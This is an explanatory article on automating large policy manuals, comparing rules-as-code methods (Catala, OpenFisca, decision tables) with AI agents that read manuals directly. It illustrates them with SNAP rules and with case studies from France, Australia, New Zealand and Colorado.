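# Getting AI agents to follow large bodies of organizational policy

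## Policy manuals and the two ways to automate them

A policy manual is the set of written instructions that an organization gives its staff for deciding individual cases, such as whether a family qualifies for food benefits or who may approve a dismissal. It includes handbooks, operating procedures and the memos that later amend them, and a large manual can run to thousands of pages. Governments have automated parts of this work for decades with encoded-rule systems, programs that decide cases by running rules that people have translated into code. In a newer method, the organization gives the manual to an AI agent without translating it into code, and tells the agent to follow it. An agent here is a language model (an AI system trained on text to read and write language) that acts through software such as email or a case database.

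The methods differ most in when the manual is interpreted. With encoded rules, people interpret it in advance for every case, while an agent has to interpret it again each time. A mistake in the code therefore repeats in every case it affects, whereas an agent may apply the same rule correctly in one case and wrongly in another.

### From statute to local habit

Caseworkers in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, work under many layers of rules. The federal government funds the program, and states or counties run it. The top layer is a statute, the Food and Nutrition Act of 2008, and the next is regulations from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Each state signs an agreement to follow the Act, the regulations and its own federally approved plan. The standard wording is in USDA's *7 CFR Part 272*, the part of the regulations that binds state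 agencies.

The state's manual comes next. USDA requires every state agency to give its staff written operating procedures, and the 2005 edition of the requirement lists manuals, instructions, directives and transmittal memos as examples. The procedures must cover many topics, including application processing, financial and nonfinancial eligibility, changes in a household's circumstances, and hearings. Memos amend the manual between editions. Local practice is at the bottom. It is the way one office has come to read an unclear paragraph, and it is often unwritten.

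A lower layer may add detail to a higher one but may not contradict it. USDA can waive a regulation for a state, for instance where geography makes the regulation unworkable, but not if the waiver would conflict with the Act or materially impair participants' rights. A worker or a program can therefore apply the manual perfectly and still decide a case unlawfully if the manual misstates the law.

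Rules also change between federal regulations and state manuals. In the 2005 federal text, USDA gave households ten days to report a change, counted from the date they learned of it. *Reporting Requirements*, a section of the SNAP manual from Montana's health department (DPHHS), keeps the ten days for migrant and seasonal farm workers and for elderly or disabled households without countable earnings, but counts them from the first payment when the change is in income. All other Montana households must report by the tenth of the following month if their gross income passes 130% of the federal poverty level. Oklahoma's *Changes after application and during the certification period* (2023) gives applicants ten *calendar* days from their notice of eligibility to report a change that follows the interview, while Montana's equivalent has only "days".

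Manuals also contain mistakes. Montana requires households to report large lottery winnings, but its manual gives the threshold as $4,250 in one part of the section and $4,500 in another, so a household that wins $4,300 must report it under one paragraph but not the other. Someone probably updated some paragraphs and missed others, as often happens in long documents. Whoever automates the section has to notice the conflict and find out from the department which figure is correct, or the software will apply one of them by accident.

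Private companies also have large policy manuals. The software company GitLab's public manual, *The Handbook*, would fill over 2,000 printed pages. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on handbooks of a more typical size, 20 to 124 pages, which experts adapted from real policies in finance, insurance, logistics, medical billing and human resources. A representative human resources handbook has 19 numbered sections, including definitions, contacts, a priority matrix with deadlines, procedures for hiring and leave, escalation paths and a library of templates. A procedure in section 12 may depend on an authority named in section 4, a deadline in section 9 and a template in section 18, so reading section 12 alone is not enough to carry it out.

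Much of a company handbook has no statute directly above it, but the lower layers still exist. In one of the test's tasks, the person who wrote a university's exit interview procedure amends it by email, and the amendment counts. In two others, the files include a superseded copy of the handbook.

### Bright-line rules and standards

Bright-line rules depend only on facts that a record can settle. For example, Montana's farm-worker households must report a change in earnings of more than $125 a month, and anyone who compares the old and new figures will reach the same answer. A standard requires judgment. Montana's staff must send a household a request for information when they learn something that appears to be "significantly conflicting information" compared with what they knew at certification. The manual defines the phrase and gives examples, such as a person approved as a household of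 one who turns out to have been living with others all along, but a worker still has to judge whether a new case is similar enough to the examples.

Some rules do not fall cleanly on one side. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in his 1958 article "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals". He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car is open to argument. Logic alone cannot settle those cases from the word "vehicle", so somebody must decide them by considering what the rule is for.

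Terms that look purely technical can have borderline cases too. Under eCFR's *Certification of Eligible Households*, the current online text of the SNAP eligibility regulation, a person who lives with others can count as a separate household if that person customarily buys food and prepares meals apart from them. This is easy to apply to two roommates who never share a meal, but harder if they cook together most weekends, and the income limit for each of them depends on the answer. So even a bright-line rule has a few borderline cases, and its numbers can depend on a word that has many more.

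### One rule, decided two ways

Here is an invented rule, much simpler than anything in a real SNAP manual:

> A household must report monthly income above $1,500 within ten days. If it does not, its benefits stop, unless it had good cause.

| Part | Words in the rule | What a decision needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined term | "household" | The manual's definition of who counts together |
| Threshold | "above $1,500" | An income figure |
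| Deadline | "within ten days" | Two dates |
| Exception | "unless it had good cause" | A check before benefits stop |
| Standard | "good cause" | Judgment about the household's reasons |

Suppose a household's monthly income rises to $1,620 and the first higher payment arrives on March 3. The household reports the change on March 20 and explains that the one adult who handles its paperwork was in hospital from March 5 to March 16.

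In an encoded-rule system, policy staff and programmers made most of the decisions long before March. They had to agree on what counts as income, which event starts the ten days (the rule leaves that out) and how to handle good cause. The program compares the recorded figures and finds that $1,620 is above $1,500 and seventeen days is more than ten. But no field in the database can settle whether the good-cause standard is met. The designers may have made the program wait for a caseworker to enter yes or no. They may have replaced the standard with a list of accepted reasons, in which case the outcome depends on whether the list includes hospital stays. Or they may have left the exception out, in which case the benefits stop.

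An agent starts with the case and the manual's text. Its language model acts by calling tools, which are functions in the surrounding software, such as searching the inbox, opening a file or updating a record. The model's context is all the text it is given for producing its next step, including its instructions, the manual passages it has opened and the results of earlier tool calls. A passage outside the context can't guide that step unless the model learned something similar in training, and what it learned may be another state's rule or last year's.

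So it matters whether the whole manual fits in the model's context. The handbooks that Panavas and colleagues used contained between 8,000 and 79,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At their average of roughly 460 tokens a page, a 2,000-page handbook would contain more than 900,000. When a manual doesn't fit, the usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's context.

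For the March case, the agent would open the household's file, find the reporting rule, and look for the definition of income, any guidance on good cause, and any later memo that changes either. It would compare the figures and dates, read the household's explanation, conclude that twelve days in hospital probably amount to good cause, and record a decision with a matching notice. In the test by Panavas and colleagues, tasks of this sort took an average of about 17 reasoning steps and 30 tool calls, and the best of thirty model configurations met every requirement in only 36.2% of attempts.

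The agent's advantage is clearest for "good cause", where it can read and weigh a hospital letter. Its advantage is much less obvious for the threshold and the deadline. A program that compares two numbers correctly once will keep doing so, while an agent gains nothing by rereading the rule each time and may miss a memo or retrieve an old version. An organization could also use both methods for the same rule, with an agent gathering the facts and passing them to code for the arithmetic.

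### From the British Nationality Act to rules as code

The idea of writing legal rules as formal logic is older than most of the computers that could run them. Layman Allen argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1957 that symbolic logic could help people draft and interpret legal documents. The best-known demonstration came from Imperial College London, where Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, described how they had put most of a statute into a form that a computer could run. They used the logic behind the programming language Prolog, in which each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions:

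> A if B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ

For example, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom, they were born after the Act took effect, and a parent was a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. To answer a question about one person, the program replaces each defined concept with its conditions, and repeats this until only plain facts are left, which the user supplies. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983 without expert legal help. The group estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules. A demonstration with about 150 of them ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

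The Act also contains standards, such as good character and "reasonable excuse". Sergot and colleagues handled these in the simplest way. They assumed that the vague condition held and stated it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". This leaves the hard part, judging whether the condition is met, to a person.

They were careful not to overstate their results. They never meant to build a working system, ran only a limited number of test cases, and had picked a fairly self-contained statute that no court had yet interpreted in 1983. They were bolder about organizations, whose internal rules they described as having "exactly the same character as legal provisions". That seems right for a company pension scheme, which the group also encoded, but harder to believe of a handbook full of contacts and templates that its own author amends by email.

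The phrase "rules as code" came much later, from New Zealand. In late January 2018, the government's Service Innovation Lab began a three-week project called Better Rules with staff from the tax authority, the business ministry, the office that drafts legislation and a software company. According to *Cracking the code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), the team tried to encode two existing laws as rules a computer can run: the Rates Rebate Act (on relief from local property taxes) and the Holidays Act. Webster, writing from inside the lab in *LabPlus*, reported that laws are difficult to encode if they weren't written with that in mind, and that some aren't suited to it at all. The team's answer was to have policy analysts, drafters and programmers write the law and the code together.

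Mohun and Roberts's *Cracking the code*, published by the OECD, brought the idea to a wider audience. It proposed that governments publish an official coded version of their rules alongside the text, mainly to avoid duplicated effort. At present, every agency and company that needs the rules in software translates them for itself, and each translation can introduce errors. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code* describes the same problem in US benefits, where organizations redo the translation every time a rule changes, working from sources that may conflict.

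Supporters disagree about how widely the idea applies. Mohun and Roberts thought it best suited to prescriptive rules that people use repeatedly. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, through its Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP), rejects that limit and treats a provision that calls for discretion as one more point where a person supplies an input. Good character was handled the same way in 1983. This works as long as a person is there to answer, so the limit still applies if the aim is to decide cases without staff.

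Rules as code is therefore narrower than the use of encoded rules. CRLP warns against applying the label to the programs that tax and social security departments have run for decades. Those departments typically wrote their programs after the law was in force, for their own operations, and didn't claim that the code was an official statement of the rules. In 2020 Mohun and Roberts knew of no large-scale use of rules as code in any government, so experience of encoded rules deciding large numbers of real cases comes from the older systems. Those systems' failures are evidence about translating rules into software and running it on people's claims, but much weaker evidence about whether official, published code would have prevented the errors.

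CRLP suggests that the two might connect as a stack of layers. The drafting office publishes only the if-then structure of a law. A government department adds code for its reading of that law, a regulator adds its guidance, and a bank or an advice agency adds its own business rules to get a program it can run. Each layer adds assumptions and is easier to challenge in court than the one below it. A program that decides SNAP cases from a state manual would be near the top of the stack.

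## Turning a manual into code

A team that turns a manual into code has to choose the authoritative sources, split them into individual rules, define the facts each rule depends on, rank rules and exceptions, attach dates, test the program on cases and have lawyers check the result. This involves interpretation, though much of it looks clerical. Manuals leave many questions of meaning to the staff who use them, and the team ends up answering those questions, sometimes without noticing.

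### Sources, rules and facts

For SNAP, federal figures are easier to collect than state rules. USDA updates the federal figures every October 1 and announces them in one place, although as PDFs. Digital Government Hub's *Exploring Rules Communication* (2023) contrasts Pennsylvania, whose manual dates its content and names the version it replaces, with Maine, which published its rules as a 174-page Word document without links. Organizations that build eligibility calculators keep their own databases of state rules, and none claims that its database is complete and accurate.

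The next step is to split the text into separate rules, because one sentence often contains several. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi, 2025) sets out a procedure for this and applies it to the Australian Copyright Act. The Act defines copyright as the exclusive right to do certain things, such as reproducing a work. This definition contains at least two rules, a permission for the owner and a prohibition for everyone else, and the words "unless the contrary intention appears" add a third. The coder then writes each rule as an if-then statement made of small claims that are either true or false, such as "copyright subsists in the work".

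Each claim depends on facts that the text rarely lists. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) works through a section of US tax law on people who sell their home. The gain is tax-free, up to a limit, if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A program for this section needs the dates of every period of ownership and residence, for both spouses if they file together, and a record of any other recent sale. Someone also has to decide how many days make up "two years".

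### The March case in code

The invented rule about reporting income above $1,500 within ten days is short enough to encode in full. Here is one version in pseudocode, which is code written for people to read:

```
FIGURES (use those in force on the date of first_payment)
  limit    $1,500              from October 1, 2025
  period   10 calendar days    from October 1, 2025

FACTS
  income          monthly total for the whole household
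  first_payment   date of the first payment at the new level
  report_date     date the office received the report, or "none"
  good_cause      "yes", "no" or "undecided" (a caseworker enters this)

DEFINITIONS
  must_report   income > limit
  deadline      first_payment + period
  late          must_report, and no report arrived by the deadline

RULES
  1. Benefits continue.
  2. Exception to 1: if late, benefits stop.
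  3. Exception to 2: if good_cause is "yes", benefits continue.
  4. Exception to 2: if good_cause is "undecided", wait for a caseworker.
```

In the March case, the program finds that $1,620 is above the limit and sets the deadline at March 13, ten days after the first higher payment, so the March 20 report is late. Rule 2 would stop the benefits, but nobody has entered anything under good cause yet, so rule 4 applies and the case is put on hold. After a caseworker reads about the hospital stay and enters "yes", rule 3 keeps the benefits going.

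The code settles several questions that the rule's two sentences leave open. It starts the ten days at the first higher payment, but it could have started them when the household learned of the raise, as the 2005 federal text does. If the employer announced the raise on February 18, the deadline would then be February 28, before any extra money had arrived. The code also counts calendar days. Ten working days would run to March 17, which would not change the result for this household but would make a report on March 16 on time.

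"Good cause" also requires the programmer to make choices. The adult came home on March 16 and reported four days later, and the rule doesn't specify whether the cause has to cover the whole delay. The code leaves that to the caseworker. It also lets the caseworker leave the question of good cause undecided instead of answering "yes" or "no". If the only options were "yes" and "no", with "no" as the starting value, the program would stop benefits in every late case before anyone had read the household's explanation. A reviewer who compared the code with the rule word by word might well find nothing wrong.

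The dates matter when staff return to an old case. Suppose the limit rises to $1,700 on April 1 and the household appeals in June. A program that stored only the current limit would apply it to March and wrongly conclude that the household never had to report.

### Three designs

The simplest way to store such rules is a decision table, with a column for each condition and a row for each combination that matters:

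| Income above limit? | Reported by deadline? | Good cause? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Any | Any | Benefits continue |
| Yes | Yes | Any | Benefits continue |
| Yes | No | Yes | Benefits continue |
| Yes | No | No | Benefits stop |
| Yes | No | Undecided | Wait for a caseworker |

Policy staff can read a decision table without training, and a missing combination is easy to spot. But ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. The "any" entries merge many of them, but a table for a rule with several layers of exceptions still soon becomes hard to check. The table also loses the order of the original text, so a reader can't tell which sentence produced which row unless someone adds a column for it.

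OpenFisca, an open-source system that began in the French government in 2011, ties calculations to dates. A variable is a quantity that belongs to a person or household for a particular period, such as March income, and may have a formula that calculates it from other variables. A parameter is a figure from the rules, such as the $1,500 limit, stored with every value it has had and the date each took effect. Formulas can also have dated versions, so a request for March 2026 uses that month's figures and formulas, no matter when someone makes it. The French government incubator beta.gouv.fr used OpenFisca for Mes Aides, an online benefits simulator described in Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022). Policy experts and developers wrote and updated the rules together.

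Separating figures from formulas saves work only if the team does it everywhere. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Policy Rules Database keeps yearly data files on eligibility, which preserve a useful history. But Digital Government Hub notes that the database's programmers wrote some rules and calculations directly into the program. When one of those rules or calculations changes, someone has to update the data and also find the right lines of code.

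Catala, a programming language that researchers in France designed with lawyers, addresses a different problem, the order in which laws state things. A statute usually gives the general case first and the exceptions afterwards. In the tax section on home sales, one paragraph caps the tax-free gain at $250,000, the next raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and a later one cancels the benefit for anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. Ordinary programs usually test the special cases first. In Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, Merigoux, one of the language's designers, argues that this reversal is one reason translations of law into code lose information. The programmer has to collect exceptions from all over the text and rearrange them, and may miss some.

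In Catala, the programmer puts a piece of code directly under each passage of the law, in the law's own order, and marks it as a default or as an exception to one. The second sentence of the reporting rule would look roughly like this, in simplified notation:

```
TEXT   "If it does not, its benefits stop,"
CODE   label stop, exception to continue:
         if late, then benefits = stopped

TEXT   "unless it had good cause."
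CODE   exception to stop:
         if good_cause, then benefits = continued
```

The logic behind this is called default logic. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko write a default in the form

> a : b / c

It means that if *a* is true, and *b* is consistent with the known facts, then *c* follows. For the reporting rule, *a* is "the report was late", *b* is "there was no good cause" and *c* is "benefits stop". If nobody has recorded anything about good cause, "there was no good cause" is consistent with the known facts, so benefits stop. A plain default therefore puts the burden on the household to show good cause in time. The manual's author may have wanted that, but someone should make that choice deliberately. Rule 4 in the pseudocode does the opposite.

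Catala's designers also used a proof-checking tool to prove that the central steps of turning Catala into runnable code preserve its meaning. The proof rules out errors in those steps, but it can't rule out mistakes in expressing the law as Catala code, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

### Why the code should follow the text

The main practical reason to keep code close to the manual's text is that manuals change constantly, and this makes the code easier to update. Suppose a memo gives households with a disabled member fifteen days to report. In a program that follows the text, the team pastes in the memo, writes one exception to the deadline beneath it and adds a start date. A lawyer can compare the new sentence with the few lines under it. If the original programmers had merged the threshold, deadline and exceptions into one long condition, somebody would first have to work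 out which parts of that condition came from the old sentence, and whether other parts of the program had copied the ten-day deadline.

In Digital Benefits Network's *Cross-Sector Insights From the Rules as Code Community of Practice* (2024), many state and local government practitioners name updating code after a rule change as a problem, and one calls the work in older systems "a scramble". Part of the cause is that some agencies don't control their own software and have to go through a separate technology department.

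Code that follows the text closely can still misinterpret it. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes how people long treated legal coding as a literal, one-to-one translation, and how recent research questions the value of that approach. A memo that redefines "household", for example, changes the result of the reporting rule without changing the rule's wording. Catala's own introductory book advises caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits, so its advice applies to a handbook on hiring or escalation.

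### How far coders agree

Coding a large manual is too much work for one person, so several people have to write code that fits together. Bhuiyan and colleagues repeat an informal estimate that a proficient coder gets through four or five pages of legal text a day.

The first experiment to measure how well it does so took place in Australia in late 2020, and Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021) first reported it in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*. Three legally trained research assistants, all with experience of coding legislation, encoded the same parts of the Copyright Act without consulting each other. In the first week they encoded four sections that allow "fair dealing" with a work for purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting. At the start of the second week they agreed on a shared list of terms in a two-hour meeting, then separately encoded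 three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of terms and rules that two coders had in common by the coders' average total.

Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi later ran a similar experiment with eight students in Dhaka. Governatori had also worked on the earlier one. The students were divided into two groups of four and given several training sessions. The groups first encoded the sections on coverage and infringement while researchers monitored them. They then encoded the fair dealing sections and one other section on their own.

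| Who encoded, and how | Terms, as written | Terms, after matching | Rules, as written | Rules, after matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three coders, no shared terms | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Three coders, shared terms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |
| Two trained groups, on their own | 46.83% | 58.22% | 18.05% | 37.5% |
| Two trained groups, monitored | 88.9% | 97.53% | 86.7% | 97.33% |

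The coders disagreed less than the 0% suggests, because a program compared their text and a different tense or an extra "the" was enough to prevent a match. The "after matching" columns give the agreement after researchers removed such differences by hand or, in the Dhaka experiment, paired terms and rules with the same meaning. Even then, the three coders shared only about one rule in six in the first week.

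Some of the remaining differences were harmless. For a provision covering works "other than a computer program", one coder wrote the exclusion as a condition inside a single rule, while another wrote a general rule with exceptions. Both versions are valid. Other differences could change a decision. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition and another split it up. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single condition risked departing from the law. The Act also lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to, and one of the three coders recorded them as ordinary facts instead of obligations.

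The Dhaka results look much better, but the comparison is rough. The 97% comes from groups that researchers were monitoring, on sections that may be easier. When the same groups worked on their own, agreement on rules fell to 37.5% even after matching, despite the training. Both experiments involved very few people. Agreement also doesn't show accuracy, since two coders who misread a section in the same way would score 100%. The most useful lesson is probably the easiest to apply, that a team should agree on its vocabulary before anyone writes a rule.

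### Testing and legal review

A test case is a set of facts with a known correct answer. Good test cases cover the edges of the rule. For the March rule, they would include income of exactly $1,500 and of $1,501, reports on day ten and day eleven, a household that never reports, and a household that reports late when nobody has decided whether it had good cause. Practitioners in the Digital Benefits Network's discussions suggested using the worksheets that frontline staff already fill in. Somebody other than the programmer worked out the answers on those worksheets, which helps because a programmer who misreads the rule will put the same mistake in both the code and the expected results.

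*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) documents how turning rules into code goes wrong. The researchers asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy: those from fraud and similar wrongdoing, family support, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". The first part of the task was to treat each type of debt separately, which involves no legal dispute.

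Only two of the fifteen tools got that part right, one from each kind of team. Some programmers read the list as a chain of conditions and concluded that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. Others thought that anyone who owed child support was barred from bankruptcy. The law students generally understood the structure, but they conveyed it through outlines and flowcharts that often did not show whether the program should stop or continue after a "yes". The programmers followed the outline even when their partner told them something different aloud.

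"Undue hardship" is similar to "good cause". Six of the nine programmer-only teams copied the phrase into a question and let the user decide. Two took a definition from disability law, and one dropped the exception, so its tool treated every student loan as permanent. All the law students recognized that the phrase was ambiguous. Five of the six mixed teams then defined it more strictly than the courts do, because strict tests are easier to code, and the sixth told the user to see a lawyer. Several of the five replaced the courts' "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have forgiven the loans of people above it.

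A benefits office that replaces "good cause" with a list of accepted reasons may likewise end up refusing people whose reasons nobody decided to exclude, because the designers forgot to list them.

Legal review did not catch the errors. In half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in testing, apparently because it looked like technical work. Yet 15 of the 19 computer scientists, and none of the six law students, were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide cases. The participants were students who had only an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to well-funded commercial projects. Still, a larger project could copy the two successful teams, in which programmers questioned what the law meant. In one, two programmers argued over competing readings until one of them looked up how the provision works. In the other, the law student learned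 enough about the code to write the instructions as if-then statements, and the programmer kept asking questions about the law.

### Unnoticed choices in French housing benefits

Professional teams with years to work on a system also make such choices. *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022) examined the calculation of French housing benefits, which pay about €18 billion a year to more than 5.5 million recipients. The rules contain six modes of calculation, four formulas and a great many exceptions. CNAF, the national family benefits agency, calculates the benefits with a program called Cristal, which dates from about 1997. CNAF had published that code, but the researchers found it unreadable. A newer version in a commercial rules product was not public.

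They therefore wrote their own program from the law, in Catala, and compared what they learned with what they could see of the official system. Merigoux (2023) notes in *Experience report* that few earlier projects had tried to replicate a program an agency was already using. The team turned 106 pages of statutes and regulations into 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing code side by side, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. The total was one and a half to two months of work for one person. At the same pace, a 2,000-page manual would take between two and a little over three years, although much of a typical manual is explanation that doesn't need encoding. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) still describes translating law into Catala by hand as labor-intensive. A later section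 covers the paper's attempt to automate it.

The replication revealed small decisions by the official programmers that no one had remarked on. The online form asks pregnant applicants for the date of conception, which is medical information, probably because it makes the calculation easier. It also simplifies the applicant's family situation in a way that could confuse people. In one borderline case, a choice between two types of housing benefit may have favored the applicant without anyone noticing. The resulting paper, *Rules, Computation and Politics*, sorts these decisions into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization", in which something is no longer visible. Because the researchers couldn't read Cristal, they had to infer the programmers' reasons.

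The law also contained mistakes. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of figures. The government corrected both in July 2022, after they were reported. The researchers regard such mistakes as a normal part of writing rules, which seems fair given Montana's lottery thresholds. A team encoding a manual therefore needs a way to send corrections back to the people who wrote it.

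The researchers also interviewed ten officials in the ministries that oversee housing benefits, and found that the software was shaping the rules. The people who draft the calculation rules at the housing ministry are public works engineers, not lawyers. If CNAF says it cannot implement a rule, they rewrite it. But the ministries have no access to CNAF's code and lack the expertise to inspect or reproduce it, so they cannot easily judge whether CNAF is right. The agency has also picked the improvement targets that the ministries set for it. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani used their own version of the code to build a simulator for the officials. It explains each step of a calculation and cites the law behind it, and the people who write the rules can use it to test them without asking CNAF.

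## How encoded rules have performed in government

The Catala housing simulator only advises officials, while CNAF's own program determines what each household receives. Most of the rules-as-code projects that governments present as successes are also calculators, where a person enters some facts and gets a non-binding answer. If the answer is wrong, the person can still apply, and the agency will look at the case afresh. A system that decides entitlements works from the agency's own records, often for more than a million people, and a wrong answer can end someone's health insurance. A good calculator is therefore only weak evidence that the same rules would work in a system that decides entitlements.

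### Calculators and trials

Mes Aides, the French benefits simulator built on OpenFisca, let a household answer one set of questions and see estimates for benefits that several agencies run separately. The household still had to apply to each agency. France's National Assembly also uses OpenFisca in LexImpact, a tool that estimates what a proposed tax change would cost and how it would affect typical households. Few people could do either calculation by hand. It is harder to tell whether Mes Aides left its users better off, because that would require finding out how many claimed a benefit they would otherwise have missed and how often the agency's decision matched the estimate.

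New South Wales went further in 2020 and published code together with a new law, the Community Gaming Regulation 2020, which covers raffles, bingo and other games that charities and clubs run to raise money. Alongside the text, the government released an OpenFisca version and an online questionnaire that shows organizers which rules apply to a planned game. This is close to what Mohun and Roberts proposed in the same year. The subject also suited the method, because organizers know what kind of game they are planning and what the prizes are worth, and anyone who doubts the answer can read the regulation before selling a ticket.

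Australia's federal government later ran a larger set of trials through GovCMS, its shared platform for agency websites. The trials began in March 2024, and GovCMS (2025) describes each one as narrow enough to go from idea to demonstration in about two months. GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)* reports a final count of 16 prototypes with 13 agencies over 18 months. The teams wrote the rules in plain English, turned them into a sequence of questions and pseudocode, and then coded them in OpenFisca. Some prototypes checked compliance with regulations, some let people assess their own eligibility for benefits, and others modeled policy changes.

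The trials ended in 2025. The service went into production on August 27, 2026, according to *GovCMS Makes Rules as Code Available in Production* (The Drop Times, 2026). Its first live use is a checker that determines whether a government agency may join the GovCMS platform. GovCMS calls the checker "simple in scope", and anyone can inspect and reuse its rules. The checker shows that the software runs in live service, but its users are government agencies, and nobody's income depends on the result.

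GovCMS's *Turning policy in to logic* lists the teams' lessons, advising agencies to start small, keep legal and policy experts involved throughout, and make sure the rules are "clearly defined and unambiguous" before starting. The last requirement would exclude much of any large policy manual. It is also in tension with another lesson, that translating policy into code often exposes ambiguities nobody had noticed.

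That second lesson has the best outside support of the claimed benefits. The French researchers who encoded housing benefits found mistakes in the law that the government then corrected. They weren't neutral, since they had designed Catala, but the government's corrections don't depend on their opinion. For the other benefits that GovCMS lists, such as consistent decisions and better service, the evidence is mostly claims by organizations that built or promote the tools. A fair test would compare the errors of people who used a calculator with those of people who read the ordinary guidance.

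### Tax offices and the older welfare systems

*Rules as Code in practice* (Lindqvist, 2026) reports that rule-based systems at the Dutch tax administration process more than 50 million decisions a year, and dates the country's use of encoded rules to 2008. The administration is now releasing its tool, ALEF (Agile Law Execution Factory), as open source. Lindqvist was summarizing an event that promoted the approach, and the figure does not show how many decisions were wrong or how many taxpayers objected. After more than a decade, the Netherlands still has difficulty with scaling and standardization. Germany's rules-as-code work is newer and has not yet produced comparable figures.

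The French tax administration (DGFiP) has been using Catala to rewrite its income tax calculation. The older program, written in the administration's own language, M, has calculated real tax bills for decades, and Catala has no comparable record. But the rewrite could produce better evidence than the housing simulator did, because DGFiP can run both programs on the same returns and trace every difference to a line of code or a sentence of law. The researchers who rebuilt the housing calculation couldn't do this with CNAF's program.

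The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), an independent auditor, examined one of the older systems, which pays Australia's welfare benefits, while the government was preparing to replace it. The auditors found that Services Australia, the agency in charge, was managing the risk of incorrect payments. It made most changes to the system on time and within budget, and few changes failed. However, it did not monitor what the system cost to run, which would have made it hard to judge how much a replacement might save.

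### Australia's abandoned replacement

The payment calculator's replacement, the Entitlement Calculation Engine (ECE), was meant to work out who qualified for payments from Centrelink, the government's welfare service, and how much each person should receive. It was part of a seven-year overhaul of Centrelink's computers that cost more than A$1.58 billion, according to iTnews' *WPIT overhaul ends after 7 years, but critical Centrelink system delayed*. Infosys won the contract in 2019 and built the engine on commercial software from Pega. iTnews' *Infosys proves new Centrelink entitlements calculation engine works* reported that Services Australia planned to use it for over half of all Centrelink payments by mid-2022, because Infosys had shown that it could scale.

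The engine missed that date. iTnews' *Centrelink's Pega-based payments engine is live* reported that it went into production in October 2022 and ran from November in what the agency called "shadow mode". It calculated age pension claims while the old system ran the same calculations, and the agency still relied on the old system's results. The engine had processed 784 claims by late June 2023, according to iTnews' *Centrelink's scrapped $191m ECE had processed just 784 claims*, and the government abandoned it a month later.

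The cost figure comes from Bill Shorten, the minister who announced the decision. In iTnews' *Gov writes off Centrelink calculation engine project after $191m spent*, he lists A$23 million in the first year, then A$44 million, A$67 million and A$57 million, for a total of A$191 million. The previous government had started the project, so Shorten had a reason to present it harshly, but the yearly sums are specific enough to check against budget records.

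*Infosys cops further public hit over Centrelink engine rejection* (2023) reports that a hearing of parliament's audit committee was told the engine took minutes over calculations that the old system finished in seconds. That is too slow for an agency that recalculates payments for millions of people. The public criticism was about speed, delay and money, and it left open whether the engine had the rules right. The failure of this very large software project therefore shows little about how well the ECE's builders translated welfare law.

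Taxpayers lost A$191 million, but because the engine ran in shadow mode, with the old system still deciding claims, its calculations couldn't cause any pensioner to lose a payment.

### Colorado's wrong rules

Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) in 2004 to determine eligibility for SNAP, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, documented more than 900 rules that programmers had encoded wrongly. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law. The total is Citron's rather than an auditor's, and it doesn't show how many people were affected, because some rules may have affected thousands of cases and others hardly any.

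Citron argues that programmers "routinely change the substance of rules" when they translate them into code, usually without meaning to make policy. The changed rule then applies to everyone, although no official adopted it and the public had no chance to comment. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributes incorrect rules in benefits systems mostly to mistakes or inattention. This fits what happened when Escher and colleagues had students translate a short passage of bankruptcy law. Colorado's programmers had far more law to translate, and their errors went into a live system.

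CBMS had other faults. In 2008 Colorado repaid the US Department of Agriculture $9.4 million because of errors in processing SNAP cases, according to a case study by the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). In 2017 the state faced questions over more than $43 million in improper Medicaid payments, caused by defects that made the system incompatible with federal requirements. Neither sum measures the harm from Citron's 900 rules. The first may include staff mistakes, and both concern the state's debts to the federal government, so neither counts families that CBMS wrongly refused.

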